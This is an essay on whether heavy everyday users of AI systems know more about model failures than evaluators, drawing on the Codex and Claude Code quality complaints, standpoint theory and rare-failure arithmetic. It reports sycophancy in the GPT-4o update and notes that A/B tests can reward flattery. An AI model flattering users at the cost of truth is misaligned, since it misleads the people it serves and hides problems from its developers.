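# Do heavy everyday users of AI systems hold privileged knowledge about model failures?

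## What does it mean to say that heavy users know something evaluators do not?

People who work with AI systems for hours a day often say they notice failures that the developers' tests missed, such as a chatbot that has started to flatter them or a coding assistant that makes mistakes it did not make last month. Developers test their models before and after release, and sometimes find nothing wrong. Whether the users then have knowledge that the testers lack depends on exactly what the users claim to know.

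One such disagreement concerned Codex, OpenAI's tool for writing and editing software. In October 2025 a growing number of users complained in public that Codex had got worse since about mid-September, when OpenAI launched a new model for it. Tibo (2025), writing for the Codex team in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, said there was "no immediate evidence from our own usage or top-line product metrics" of a decline. The team investigated anyway for about a week and found several small faults, but no single large one that would explain a steady decline. So the users who said "it has changed" had a point, although nobody had yet shown what had changed or for how many of them.

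### Users, evaluators and failures

A heavy user here is someone who uses an AI system for many hours a week in ordinary work or life, not as a paid tester. An evaluator is someone whose job is to test models at a developer, an outside institute or a government body.

By these definitions, an OpenAI engineer who writes code with Codex all day is a heavy user, and the "own usage" in the team's statement refers to people like that. Presumably they spent at least as many hours with the tool as the people complaining did (the team published no hours for either group), yet they noticed nothing. They were probably running a different version that lacked the fault, so their hours of use were little help in finding it. The team responded in part by moving all of OpenAI's staff onto the same set-up as outside customers, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* promises a similar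 change after a similar episode with that company's coding tool.

It is hard to say how many heavy users there are, because most surveys measure how often people use AI, not for how long, and even a daily user may spend only five minutes on it. Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026) reports Gallup's finding that 52% of US workers used AI in their jobs in the second quarter of 2026, 30% used it frequently and 15% used it daily. The threshold for the 52% figure is low. Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* reports that Gallup's survey of 23,717 employees the quarter before counted anyone who used AI at least a few times a year as a user, and anyone who used it at least a few times a week as a frequent user.

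According to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), the average Claude Code user spends 20 hours a week with the tool. This is the most useful figure on hours of use, but it doesn't show how many people spend far more, and it covers only one coding tool, not the chatbots that people consult about their health or their marriages.

A model failure is behaviour that the developer did not intend, or that the user would reject if fully informed. The term includes faults in the software around the model, because users usually cannot tell which part of the product went wrong. Much of what the Codex team found was outside the model. Some older hardware performed slightly worse than the rest. Also, when a conversation nears the model's length limit, Codex summarises it and starts again from the summary, a routine called compaction. Accuracy fell as the number of compactions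 in a session grew.

The words "if fully informed" are there to cover failures that users may enjoy, such as sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests.

### How developers check a model before release

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually plain outline of the process as it stood in spring 2025. The company published it after releasing an update that made GPT-4o markedly more sycophantic and withdrawing that update within days.

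The process starts with offline evaluations. Staff run a fixed set of test prompts on the new model and score the answers before any customer sees it. OpenAI's sets cover mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness, and the company treats the scores as a proxy for how useful the model will be. Using the same questions each time lets staff compare the new model's scores with an old one's, but the set contains only the situations that somebody thought to include.

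OpenAI's staff experts then spend a good deal of time simply talking to the model, in sessions the company calls "vibe checks", to catch what the scored tests miss. Separate safety evaluations can block a launch. At the time, these mainly covered direct harm by malicious users, while tests for invented facts and deception were used more to track progress than to stop a release. For its most capable models and risky new products, OpenAI also uses red teaming, in which people inside and outside the company deliberately try to make the model fail.

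If the model still looks like an improvement, OpenAI gives it to a small number of customers in an A/B test. It compares them with everyone else on how often they press thumbs up or thumbs down, which of two answers they prefer, and how much they use the product. After full release, it keeps monitoring usage and feedback. The company said that in future it would let behaviour and personality problems block a launch, and would sometimes add an early trial with volunteers.

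So users already take part in the testing, at the A/B stage and afterwards, but developers receive only a count from most of them. Somebody who thinks "it agrees with everything I say lately" can press thumbs down, which adds one to the total without recording the reason. The Codex team ran into this limit. The problem had not shown up in its headline metrics, and one of its first steps was to rebuild the feedback command so that people could describe a problem in their own words and engineers could trace the conversation to the machine that had handled it. Engineers were soon sorting through more than a hundred reports a day.

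### Four things a person might know about a failure

"Users noticed it first" can mean that they knew something was wrong, how often it happened, what caused it, or whether it mattered to the people affected. Users can easily know one of these things without knowing the others, as one of the smaller Codex faults shows.

Some users saw Codex begin an answer in English and switch languages mid-sentence, to Korean in the example Tibo gives. Anyone who saw this could tell at once that something was wrong, even without long experience. But users could not tell from their own screens how common it was. The team estimated that it affected less than 0.25% of sessions, which required access to everybody's sessions. Users also could not see the cause, a bug in constrained sampling that pushed the model into unfamiliar sequences. Constrained sampling limits which piece of text the model can produce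 next, so that the output follows a required format. How much the switch mattered depended on whether the user could read Korean, because the Korean half of the answer explained how to change the code.

Detecting a failure is different from diagnosing its cause, but people who are good at detection often move straight on to diagnosis. When users of Claude complained of a decline in the spring of 2026, much of the speculation was that Anthropic had weakened the model on purpose to save money or scarce computing power, as Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reported. Anthropic eventually traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model, but its explanation did little to quell the talk of a computing shortage, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*. Perhaps the sceptics were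 right that scarcity was a reason for those changes, but users could not tell whether it was from what they saw on their screens.

Gradual changes are harder to detect reliably. Axios also mentions habituation, in which a tool that once seemed magical becomes ordinary, expectations rise and users start to notice its old flaws. They would then sincerely report a decline in a model that had not changed, and heavy users might be the most prone to this because they get used to things fastest. This makes mass complaints hard to interpret. *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore* (Walker, 2026) reports that in a poll of Android Authority's readers, over 60% of more than 1,200 voters said Google's Gemini had got worse in recent months. The voters were self-selected, 5.6% of them did not use Gemini, and the published results do not separate heavy users from light ones.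 The poll is good evidence that many people feel a decline, but it cannot show whether Gemini got worse or users came to expect more.

Sometimes users and evaluators are both right because they are measuring different things. Codex users said that tasks were taking much longer. The team tracked response times closely and found that they had, if anything, improved. When engineers read individual reports, they found cases in which the model kept retrying a task and allowed itself a longer wait each time, so users were kept waiting even though the servers responded promptly.

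Users can also diagnose faults. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch describes how he found one that the October investigation had missed. Since the start of that month, whenever Codex started up, it had deleted settings that tell other programs where to find the libraries they need for fast calculation. On machines that relied on those settings, any calculation Codex launched fell back to a slow method without an error message. In Fitch's test, a job that should have taken about 0.24 seconds took 2.71. He reported the cause on 8 January 2026, and OpenAI accepted a fix the next day. His account also advertises his services and is critical of OpenAI's engineers, but OpenAI thanked him in its release notes.

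### Hours of use, number of users, skill and expertise

Fitch's account of his discovery draws mostly on a specialist's knowledge of how programs start up and find their libraries. He does not say how many hours he spent with Codex, so his account does not show that heavy use led to the discovery. Someone without that knowledge could use Codex for sixty hours a week and never think to look there. Heavy users often have other advantages, and an argument about what heavy use reveals has to separate its effects from theirs.

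The first is sheer number of users. Take a fault that strikes 0.25% of sessions at random, which is the upper limit the Codex team gave for the language-switching bug. A person who opens ten sessions has about a 2.5% chance of meeting it at least once. For a person who opens 400, the chance is 1 − 0.9975<sup>400</sup>, or about 63%. That is a real advantage for the heavy user. But suppose that four million people, the number of active Codex users that OpenAI claimed in April 2026 according to Nolan, open a single session each. About 10,000 of them will meet the fault, and not one of those 10,000 needs to be a heavy user. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users at the same date. With a public of that size, thousands of people can report a failure that evaluators missed without any of them having special insight. (Real faults also cluster on particular machines and set-ups, so a heavy user whose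 set-up happens to escape a fault may never see it, however many sessions they open.)

Skill with AI is different again. It means knowing how to phrase a request, which settings to change and when to start a new conversation. Long use probably builds this skill, though not in everyone. The skill may even hide failures. The Codex team advises people to keep conversations short, and a user who already did so would rarely have run into the compaction problem.

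Another kind of knowledge is expertise in the subject of the task. Anthropic tried to measure this in a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. A model read each transcript and rated the person's apparent expertise at that particular task on a five-point scale, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected them. The rating did not depend on job title. A senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner, while an accountant who has never written Python counts as an expert if they know which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce and catch the case it gets wrong.

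Sessions with novices reached what the study calls verified success, which requires hard evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time. For users at the middle of the expertise scale or above, the rate was 28 to 33%. Having a software job made much less difference, with a rate of about 30% compared with 26% for everyone else. These results measure whether people finished tasks, not whether they noticed failures. The study could not cleanly test whether experts catch more errors, because it counted correcting Claude as a sign of expertise. It also compared people by expertise and occupation, not by hours of use. Still, the accountant is a useful example. That person sees the mistake because they know accounts, and a colleague who used Claude ten times as much without that knowledge would probably miss it.

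### A weak claim and a strong one

The statement that heavy users know something evaluators do not can mean two things. The weak privilege claim is that heavy users tend to have better evidence, skill or motive for noticing failures, but that others could acquire the same. The strong privilege claim is that heavy use gives knowledge of failures that evaluators cannot in principle get, so evaluators should defer to it. Both claims adapt an idea from standpoint theory, a tradition in philosophy and social science about how people's position in society affects what they can know.

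The Codex episode fits the weak claim fairly well. Users had evidence that the team lacked, and the team obtained much of it by adopting the users' set-up and reading their conversations. Fitch's bug outlasted those efforts by more than two months, which shows that evidence evaluators "could acquire" may still take them a while to get. Yet OpenAI learned what he knew almost as soon as he wrote it down as a short test that its engineers could run. The strong claim would need a failure that evaluators still could not recognise with the same version of the product, the same conversations and as much time as they wanted. Deferring to users would need a further argument, since someone can be the only person able to feel that something is wrong and still be mistaken about how common it is or what caused it.

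## What does standpoint theory claim, and does it fit people who use AI heavily?

Standpoint theory began as a theory about workers and women. Its defenders, mostly feminist philosophers and social scientists writing since the 1970s, hold that people with little power in a society can be better placed than the powerful to understand parts of it. But they attach conditions to this advantage, and several of them reject the strong privilege claim even for the groups they write about. Substituting heavy users for workers or women, and AI companies for employers or men, is therefore not enough to show that heavy users have privileged knowledge.

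### From the factory to the household

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* traces the idea to Hegel's account of a master and a slave. Later readers concluded from it that oppression is easier to understand from the slave's side. Karl Marx, Friedrich Engels and later Georg Lukács applied this lesson to factory workers. Workers who have to sell their labour for a wage face facts about the wage system every day that the factory's owner can ignore. The prevailing ideas of the time also suit the owner and tend to hide those facts.

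In 1983 the political theorist Nancy Hartsock made a similar argument about women. As Wylie recounts in *Feminist Philosophy of Science* (2012), Hartsock pointed out that women worked for wages and then did most of the work of looking after other people at home, so they dealt directly with needs that men could leave to somebody else. (Hartsock also relied on a psychoanalytic theory of how boys and girls form their identities, which Wylie, though sympathetic to her, considers too crude to be plausible.)

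The sociologist Dorothy Smith turned the idea into a way of doing research. She urged researchers to start with what people at the margins of a social setting do and understand, and to use those people's own categories. With Alison Griffith, she studied how the school day relies on mothers' unpaid work, such as making lunches and tutoring.

Patricia Hill Collins, another sociologist, described the "outsider within", a person who belongs to an institution but not fully. Collins knew her discipline's assumptions about families and poverty from the inside, and knew from her own life as a black woman with a working-class background where they did not fit. Standpoint theorists often call this double vision. The encyclopedia gives the example of New Zealand, where Māori had to learn English to survive colonisation but the colonists did not need to learn Māori. As a result, only Māori gained some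 access to both worlds.

### Three theses, and one that standpoint theorists reject

Philosophers now usually break the theory into three theses. One, the situated knowledge thesis, is that what people can know depends partly on their place in society. In an example the encyclopedia borrows from Terri Elliot, one person walks up to a building and sees the entrance, while another arrives in a wheelchair and sees a flight of stairs with no ramp.

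The achievement thesis adds that an experience like this is not yet a standpoint. People earn a standpoint by working out, usually together, why they have the experiences they have and who benefits from the arrangement. The philosopher Sandra Harding contrasted it with a perspective, which anyone can have "simply by 'opening one's eyes'". In an example from Wylie's history, women who had to put up with sexual advances at work had no agreed name for what was happening, and many assumed that their own case was unique. When they compared their experiences, they found that the cases were alike, and the concept of sexual harassment came out of that work.

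The epistemic privilege thesis, also called the inversion thesis, is that people who have achieved such a standpoint know some things, mainly about how power works, better than others do.

Critics often say that standpoint theorists also hold the automatic privilege thesis, that belonging to an oppressed group is enough to make someone know better. Wylie says it is hard to find a standpoint theorist who ever held it. Tilton (2024), in *That's Above My Paygrade*, points out that the thesis cannot explain why some oppressed people sincerely believe the ideas that keep them down. The equivalent claim about AI would be "I use it ten hours a day, so I'm right about it", which standpoint theory does not support.

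### Having the evidence and knowing what it means

Toole (2023), in *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood*, argues that philosophers have conflated two benefits under the term "epistemic privilege". Toole uses "epistemic advantage" for the benefit a person gets from a social location and reserves "epistemic privilege" for the benefit of an achieved standpoint.

Toole defines epistemic advantage using an idea from the philosophy of disagreement, where two people are epistemic peers if they are equally likely to be right about a question. Suppose two friends work out a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. They are peers if they have equally good evidence and are equally good at arithmetic. But one friend has more evidence if the other never looked at the bill, and reasons better from the same evidence if the other has drunk too much wine to do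 the sum. So a person has an epistemic advantage on a question if they have more of the relevant evidence or reason better from it.

This makes the claim about oppressed people fairly modest. They tend to have more evidence about oppression because they live with it, and more motive to understand it because it harms them. They may also develop habits of attention, as people generally do with recurring patterns, though none of these advantages is guaranteed. Toole's evidence includes a study of outsiders in problem-solving contests.

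Toole then considers the obvious objection that if privileged knowledge comes with membership in a social group, outsiders can never have it. People accept that an oncologist knows more about cancer than a patient does, because the oncologist trained for it and others could do the same. But most people cannot train to become a member of another social group.

Toole answers that it comes from consciousness-raising, a practice in which people meet, identify what their experiences have in common and develop a critical view of the reasons. Like professional training, this gives people concepts that help them notice things. Someone who has the concept of colorism, prejudice in favour of lighter skin, will notice that light-skinned black actresses appear on magazine covers more often than dark-skinned ones, which a reader without the concept may well miss. Consciousness-raising also helps people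 draw better conclusions from what they notice, just as a doctor may infer something from a medical file that the patient reading it would not.

Toole concludes that being oppressed may be necessary for some of the advantages of a location, but does not guarantee them. Being oppressed is neither necessary nor sufficient for the privileged knowledge that comes with a standpoint. That knowledge depends on consciousness-raising, which people outside the group can also do by drawing on what members tell them and what they observe for themselves.

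However, it is difficult to determine who has achieved a standpoint, which weakens the comparison with training. Toole acknowledges this problem and leaves it for others. Medical schools set exams, and a doctor whose diagnoses are usually wrong will eventually find out. AI users' claims can sometimes be checked too, since engineers can try to reproduce a fault that a user reports.

Heavy users can have an advantage of location or a useful habit of attention, but neither is a standpoint in Toole's sense. The Codex users who noticed that their tasks were taking longer had an advantage of location, because they had evidence that was missing from the team's response-time figures. Someone who has read thousands of a model's answers may also have a habit of attention that lets them notice a change of tone at once, although how far to trust that habit depends on what feedback they have had.

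### Could an outsider find out the same thing?

Lidal Dror, a philosopher whose work Toole discusses, asked in 2022 why oppressed people would know more about oppression, if they do. This question bears directly on the difference between the weak privilege claim and the strong one. Oppressed people might tend to have more relevant experiences and more reason to think about them. In that case the advantage is contingent, meaning that it depends on how things usually go, and an outsider who took enough trouble could catch up. Or living through oppression might give them knowledge that nobody could get any other way.

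Dror concluded that the advantage is contingent and that oppressed people have none in principle, except when what an experience is like for a person affects whether that person's claim is true. For instance, a person has an authority that a bystander lacks about whether a remark humiliated them, because that depends partly on how it felt. But an outsider with the payroll can find out whether a company pays women less than men, because that does not depend on how anything felt. Dror inferred that if privileged people could know about oppression, they are often to blame for not knowing.

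The exception also applies fairly well to chatbots. If a user says that a conversation left them feeling foolish or under pressure, an evaluator has no better source. But the user's feelings cannot settle whether the model does this to most people, or does it more than last month's version did, because those claims are about other conversations. Manipulation is a harder case, because influence that bypasses a person's judgement may not feel like anything. Walter and Mossner (2026), in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Value of Emotions*, have since asked whether oppressed people also have an affective advantage, so the question of what feelings contribute is still open.

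Dror's contingent advantage is close to the weak privilege claim. On both views, some people can have better evidence and stronger motives, and others could catch up. But Dror and Toole are writing about knowledge of oppression, while the weak claim covers any fault in an AI product, most of which have little to do with anyone's power over others. The weak claim is also easier to satisfy than Toole's epistemic privilege, because a user with a lot of evidence and no interest in critical reflection can satisfy it.

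Standpoint theory fits the strong claim less closely. That claim combines two ideas that the philosophers treat separately, that evaluators cannot get the knowledge heavy users have and that they should defer to those users. Dror's exception gives some support to the first idea, but only for claims about what an experience was like, which are a small part of what evaluators want to know.

### The view that outsiders are bound to stay ignorant

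The closest relative of the strong claim in this literature is what Tilton calls the strong epistemic disadvantage thesis. On this view, socially dominant people face limits on what they can know about other people's oppression. They cannot escape these limits, and the limits concern important matters, not details. Standpoint theorists seldom assert this directly, but Tilton shows that it follows from two claims that both have support in their writings:

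1. Only people in a marginalised social position can achieve the corresponding standpoint.
2. People without that standpoint face strong, substantive limits on what they can know.

Tilton rejects the first claim by comparing two white feminists. Susan Brownmiller's 1975 book on rape repeated the myth that black men are especially likely to commit it, and Angela Davis criticised her for this. Being white made Brownmiller's mistake more likely but not inevitable, since Gerda Lerner, who was also white, had already exposed the same myth in 1972.

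Tilton also thinks the thesis does harm because it excuses comfortable people from trying. If they cannot know, nobody can blame them for not finding out. An AI company that accepted the strong privilege claim would have the same excuse. It would have little reason to have evaluators spend longer with the product or read more of its users' conversations if doing so could never teach them what the users know.

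Toole reports an older objection from critics such as Susan Hekman and Cassandra Pinnick, who doubted that standpoint theory was compatible with the principle that evidence must be open to everyone. If only marginalised people can get certain evidence, it is hard to see how anybody else could weigh it. Toole replies that critics, and some standpoint theorists, have confused the location with the standpoint. Outsiders may be unable to have certain experiences, but they can hear about them and help make sense of them. This reply is often even easier to make for AI failures, because the user can share the whole conversation.

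Hekman and the philosopher Helen Longino raised a harder problem, known as the bias paradox. If everybody's knowledge depends on their social position, there is no neutral place from which to judge that one position gives a better view than another, yet standpoint theorists make that judgement. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two replies. Harding called for "strong objectivity", which requires inquirers to keep examining their own assumptions as well as their subject. Kristina Rolin argued that judging between standpoints does not require a foundation outside all of them, because people in any particular inquiry can start from standards they have no current reason to doubt.

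The paradox is a bigger problem for some AI failures than for others. Users and engineers agree about what it means for a calculation to run too slowly, so Fitch could prove his point to people who had never had the problem. They might not agree about whether a warm, encouraging answer is kind or sycophantic. In that case they have fewer of Rolin's shared standards to appeal to, and an evaluator who overrules the users may only be choosing one taste over another.

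### Which users, and how clearly do they see?

Critics have also accused standpoint theorists of essentialism, the assumption that all women (or all members of any group) share some fixed nature. Some early work gave grounds for the charge. Evelyn Fox Keller linked a detached style of science to how boys grow up, and contrasted it with the geneticist Barbara McClintock's sympathetic absorption in her maize plants. Stephen Jay Gould replied that he could name many successful male scientists who worked as McClintock did.

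Wylie replies, following Linda Alcoff, that a social group can make a large difference to its members' lives even if its borders are vague and its members are very unlike one another. Wylie leaves open whether the group also makes a difference to what they know, which researchers have to settle case by case. *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems* (2021) likewise treats epistemic advantage as dependent on context and in need of empirical investigation. Heavy users do not need a common nature either, but somebody still has to show that hours of use make people better at noticing the failure in question.

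Groups also overlap, so it is unclear which marginalized group has the privileged standpoint. Early critics worried that "the feminist standpoint" would turn out to be that of white, middle-class academics. Standpoint theorists responded by speaking of many standpoints, and Collins and bell hooks developed black feminist versions. This solves that problem, but a standpoint also needs shared experience, and the more finely one divides a group, the fewer people share any given experience.

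Heavy users fall into many distinct groups. A programmer who works in Codex all day, a student who drafts essays with a chatbot and someone who talks to a companion app every night may encounter few of the same failures. When journalists report that "power users" have noticed a decline, it is worth finding out which kind of users they mean.

Toole reports that Dror's reasons why oppressed people may fail to gain any advantage include motives for not looking too closely and false consciousness, the Marxist term for accepting ideas that serve the people who have power over you. Uma Narayan made a related point, which Wylie quotes with approval. Oppressed people may see the effects of oppression clearly and still lack "a detailed causal/structural analysis" of how it arose, partly because others have denied them the education that theorising requires.

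Narayan's point is very close to the difference between detecting a problem and diagnosing it. The users who complained about Claude in the spring of 2026 could likewise see the effects but not the cause.

Standpoint theorists can reply that this is why they have an achievement thesis, which says that experience is only the material for a standpoint and that achieving one takes work. That is a fair reply, but if anyone who gets things badly wrong is said not to have achieved a standpoint, the claim that standpoints bring better knowledge becomes very hard to test. Tilton and Toole both leave the criteria for achievement to future work. Until someone supplies them, an AI company could not check whether users have achieved a standpoint.

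### Should evaluators defer?

Even if users know more, it does not follow that evaluators should simply accept their verdict. The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò has attacked this step in the case of race. In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, he describes a conversation with a woman who assumed that his experience gave him insight she lacked. He is black, but he was also a tenure-track professor, and he thought she had misjudged which of them had more power. He is criticising the habit of deferring to marginalised people, not the basic claims of standpoint theory. According to Jacobin's *Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò* (2022), he thinks this habit caricatures marginalised people, gives disproportionate power to the elite among them and weakens relationships between people working for the same thing.

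His point about elites applies to AI. A company will probably hear most from heavy users with large followings, technical vocabulary and friends on the staff, so a policy of deferring to heavy users would in practice mean deferring to that group. Someone who talks to a chatbot for six hours a day because they have nobody else to talk to may know more about how it flatters people, but the company is unlikely to meet with them.

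Some philosophers defend deference within limits. Chamberlain (2024), in *Moral testimony and epistemic privilege*, reports arguments that people should typically defer to marginalised people's moral testimony about their own experiences of being marginalised. These arguments would not cover claims about how software works. Cardiff University's *Zetetic standpoint epistemology* concerns a more modest policy of seeking out evidence from oppressed people, and leaves open whether moral reasons could justify something closer to full deference. It also suggests that social location can serve as a proxy for the actual sources of an advantage when nobody can observe them directly.

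Hours of use could serve as this kind of stand-in. A company that knows nothing else about a complaint may reasonably take it more seriously if it comes from someone who uses the product all day. Once engineers can read the conversation itself, they learn much less from the number of hours.

Liam Kofi Bright makes a different argument for deference. In *Duboisian leadership through standpoint epistemology* he argues that, under conditions often found in real oppression, others ought to defer to the majority view among the marginalised on questions that matter to them. He draws on W. E. B. Du Bois and on research on the Condorcet jury theorem. In the theorem's simplest form, if voters judge independently and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the number of voters grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority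 of 101 voters is right about 98% of the time. But if each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, adding voters makes the majority less reliable. When each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

Bright gives up the achievement thesis because he suspects that it lets educated people decide in advance what the oppressed ought to think. A defender of the thesis can answer that a majority may have absorbed the ideas that keep it oppressed, and that counting votes does not show how the voters formed their opinions. A standpoint also does not have to be a fixed doctrine, since people have good reason to revise an analysis of their situation that does not fit their experience.

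The Android Authority poll on Gemini shows how heavily Bright's argument depends on assumptions about the voters. If they had judged independently, and each had been even slightly more likely to be right than wrong, such a clear majority would be close to proof. But habituation pushes everyone's opinion the same way, and readers of one website see the same complaints, so adding more voters does not cancel out the errors they share.

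### Better judges or a better mix of judges

Jeong (2024), in *Epistemic Diversity and Epistemic Advantage*, separates two reasons for including people whom an institution has tended to leave out. The first, the epistemic diversity thesis, is that a varied group does better than a uniform one, even if no member is a better judge than any other. Its members bring different information, notice different assumptions, and have different biases, which are less likely to add up to a shared mistake. The second, the thesis of epistemic advantage, is that an oppressed position improves an individual's capacity for inquiry, once differences in money, training and other resources are set aside, and provided that the person has developed a critical awareness of that position.

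For the advantage thesis to be interesting, Jeong argues, the advantage has to extend over a subject that someone has marked out on independent grounds. A low-caste Indian woman who does development research may well be the best person to understand the trouble that women like her have in getting relief after a disaster. That does not yet make her better at development studies as a whole. And if one defines the subject as "the things she is well placed to know", the claim is true but trivial. (Jeong calls this the weak version of the thesis, which is a different use of "weak" from the weak privilege claim.)

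The claim that heavy users know most about the failures only heavy users run into is trivial in this way. A claim about their knowledge is worth arguing about only if it concerns a kind of failure that can be defined without mentioning heavy users, such as sycophancy or errors in long coding sessions.

Jeong's distinction also affects which users a company should look for. If users catch failures because each of them is a better judge, the company should look for the heaviest users. If they catch failures because they are numerous and varied, it would gain more from a wider range of users, including people who open the product twice a month. A panel of only heavy users might even be worse in one respect, since they have probably all got used to the same things.

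### Are heavy users in the right position?

None of these philosophers measured anyone's AI use, so their work cannot show that hours of use produce knowledge. It can only help decide which parts of the argument about oppression still make sense when applied to heavy users.

The situated knowledge thesis survives easily. In the Codex episode, what people noticed seems to have depended on which set-up they were running.

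The dependence that standpoint theory describes partly applies to heavy AI users. They build their working day around a system that somebody else controls and can change without asking them. They see its output but not its workings, and they have good reason to learn how it tends to behave. This resembles double vision only slightly. In Toole's account, oppressed people have to learn how the powerful see things because the powerful can hurt them, and the powerful have no matching need to learn about them. A programmer with a Claude Code subscription does not have to learn how Anthropic's evaluators think, but Anthropic has a strong commercial reason to learn how the programmer thinks, because the programmer can cancel and go to a rival. Many heavy users are also well-paid professionals, and some work for AI companies.

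Tilton notes that a car mechanic knows more about cars than most of us do, and a French person knows more about French culture, simply from experience. She objects that one rival account of standpoints would make marginalisation no more special than this. In her view, marginalisation also exposes people to demeaning stories about themselves that they can tell are false, and gives them a strong interest in exposing the arrangement behind those stories. A user whose code keeps breaking while the company's metrics look healthy does feel some friction between the official account and their own experience, but the metrics don't portray the user as inferior. On Tilton's account, most heavy AI users are therefore like the mechanic. They may know a great deal, but standpoint theory was not designed to explain that kind of knowledge.

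The best case for a closer likeness is sycophancy. Standpoint theorists think that the powerful overlook certain facts because they benefit from overlooking them, and a developer can be in that position. If people press thumbs up when a model flatters them and then use it more, an A/B test will record the flattery as an improvement, and the company will make money from the mistake. This is more serious than forgetting to include a question in a test. But it hardly makes heavy users better placed to notice the problem. Unlike the woman putting up with a colleague's advances, who did not enjoy them, a flattered user may enjoy the flattery and so have a motive for not noticing it. OpenAI also withdrew its sycophantic update within days, which suggests that its incentive to overlook the problem was not overwhelming.

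Some heavy users are in a position like that of the workers Marx described. For example, a call-centre worker's employer may require them to use an AI assistant, set its rules and measure them by the results. The worker cannot switch to a rival product, and may learn things about the system that the managers who bought it would rather not hear. But standpoint theory applies to the worker because of the job rather than the amount of use, so a colleague on the same terms who works half the hours is in much the same position.

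### Standpoints in AI evaluation

Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, apply standpoint theory to the people who label data and test models. They focus on marginalised groups rather than heavy users, and they argue philosophically, without running a new experiment or measuring anyone's AI use. They are concerned about developers discarding disagreement. Suppose several people label a post as hateful or harmless and the majority decides. If only one of them belongs to a community that knows a phrase in the post as an insult, the best-informed person is outvoted. As an example of the damage, they cite systems that wrongly flagged posts in African American English as toxic.

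Fazelpour and Fleisher think that hiring more labellers from the community concerned can fail to solve the problem, because a standpoint has to be achieved and group membership does not guarantee it. The developer might miss the community's insight while wrongly believing it has been included. They recommend working with community leaders, experts and advocacy groups, who are more likely to have done the thinking a standpoint requires. They also want developers to collect people's reasons as well as their verdicts. In one of their examples, an evaluator sees a privacy risk in a model's answer because she knows of other datasets, unknown to her colleagues, that somebody could combine with it. If the developer records only the votes, her judgement looks like an odd personal opinion.

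Both recommendations apply to users. A count of thumbs up and thumbs down is also a vote without reasons, and the one person who has understood the problem can be outvoted. A company that recruited testers purely by hours of use would repeat the mistake that Fazelpour and Fleisher describe, with hours in place of demographic group.

### What an achieved user standpoint would require

If the achievement thesis is right, heavy users would have to do more than complain in the same place to gain a standpoint. They would need to compare actual conversations, because two people who both say "it's got worse" may have met different faults. They would also need to name the patterns they found precisely enough for someone else to recognise a new case. Finally, they would need a way to check their explanations, which the users who complained about Claude did not have.

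Heavy users would also have to examine their own position. Long use may have raised their expectations or taught them to avoid situations in which a model fails. They may also have come to enjoy the model's praise. Since standpoint theory is about power, they would have to understand how developers decide what counts as a failure, including which test results would lead them to stop a launch and who benefits when certain kinds of complaints never reach them.

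If standpoints come in degrees, as Tilton suggests, people could benefit from doing only some of this work. They wouldn't have to be heavy users, either. An evaluator could achieve the same standpoint by using the product for real tasks, reading users' conversations and arguing with them about what the conversations meant. So could someone who uses the product for an hour a week, although they would have to rely more on what other people told them.

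## Why might everyday use reveal failures that testing misses?

The most obvious reason is that everyday use involves far more prompts than testing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) points out that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of prompts, while the public sends models billions a day. But this advantage belongs to the public as a whole, and an individual user doesn't necessarily share it. Everyday use may have other advantages over testing, and for each one it matters whether a person needs many hours with the product to get it.

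### How often people run into a rare failure

The calculation for the language-switching bug in Codex works for any failure rate. If a failure occurs at random in a fraction *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* conversations is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, because (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> is the chance that it occurs in none of them.

If a failure occurs in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, an evaluator who runs 1,000 test prompts has about a 9.5% chance of seeing it, and would need about 30,000 prompts to have a 95% chance. A heavy user who has 50 conversations a day would encounter it about once every 200 days, while someone who has one a day would encounter it about once every 27 years. After three weeks, the heavy user has had more conversations than the evaluator ran prompts, and so is more likely to have encountered the failure. But a million people who have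 one conversation each would encounter about 100 cases in total, and the heavy user would need 55 years to have a million conversations.

Users also don't notice every failure they meet. If people recognise this one only a tenth of the time, the heavy user notices it about once in five and a half years and will probably take it for a fluke. The million occasional users notice it about ten times. None of them can see a pattern either, but a developer who collects their reports can. A large group of occasional users is therefore more likely than one heavy user to reveal rare, evenly spread failures, provided that somebody reads their reports.

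Many failures are spread unevenly across prompts. Jones and colleagues use a more general formula, in which each prompt has its own probability of producing the bad behaviour, and the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)…(1 − *p*<sub>*n*</sub>). They estimate these probabilities by having the model answer each prompt many times. Many prompts that nearly always get a safe answer occasionally get a bad one, and much of the total risk often comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities.

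Heavy users are more likely to encounter a failure that is concentrated in the kind of task they do. Suppose a failure affects 1 in 10,000 conversations overall, but every case occurs in one kind of task that makes up 1% of conversations. The failure rate within that task is then 1 in 100, so someone who has 50 conversations a day, all on that task, would see the failure about every other day. Heavy users who never do the task won't see it, and neither will evaluators who leave the task out of their tests, however many prompts they run. This is the best argument from exposure for listening to heavy users, but it applies only to those whose work includes the affected task.

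Evaluators can partly make up for the small size of their tests. Jones and colleagues use the riskiest prompts in a small test to forecast the risk across a much larger number of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. However, the method assumes that the test prompts resemble the ones people will send.

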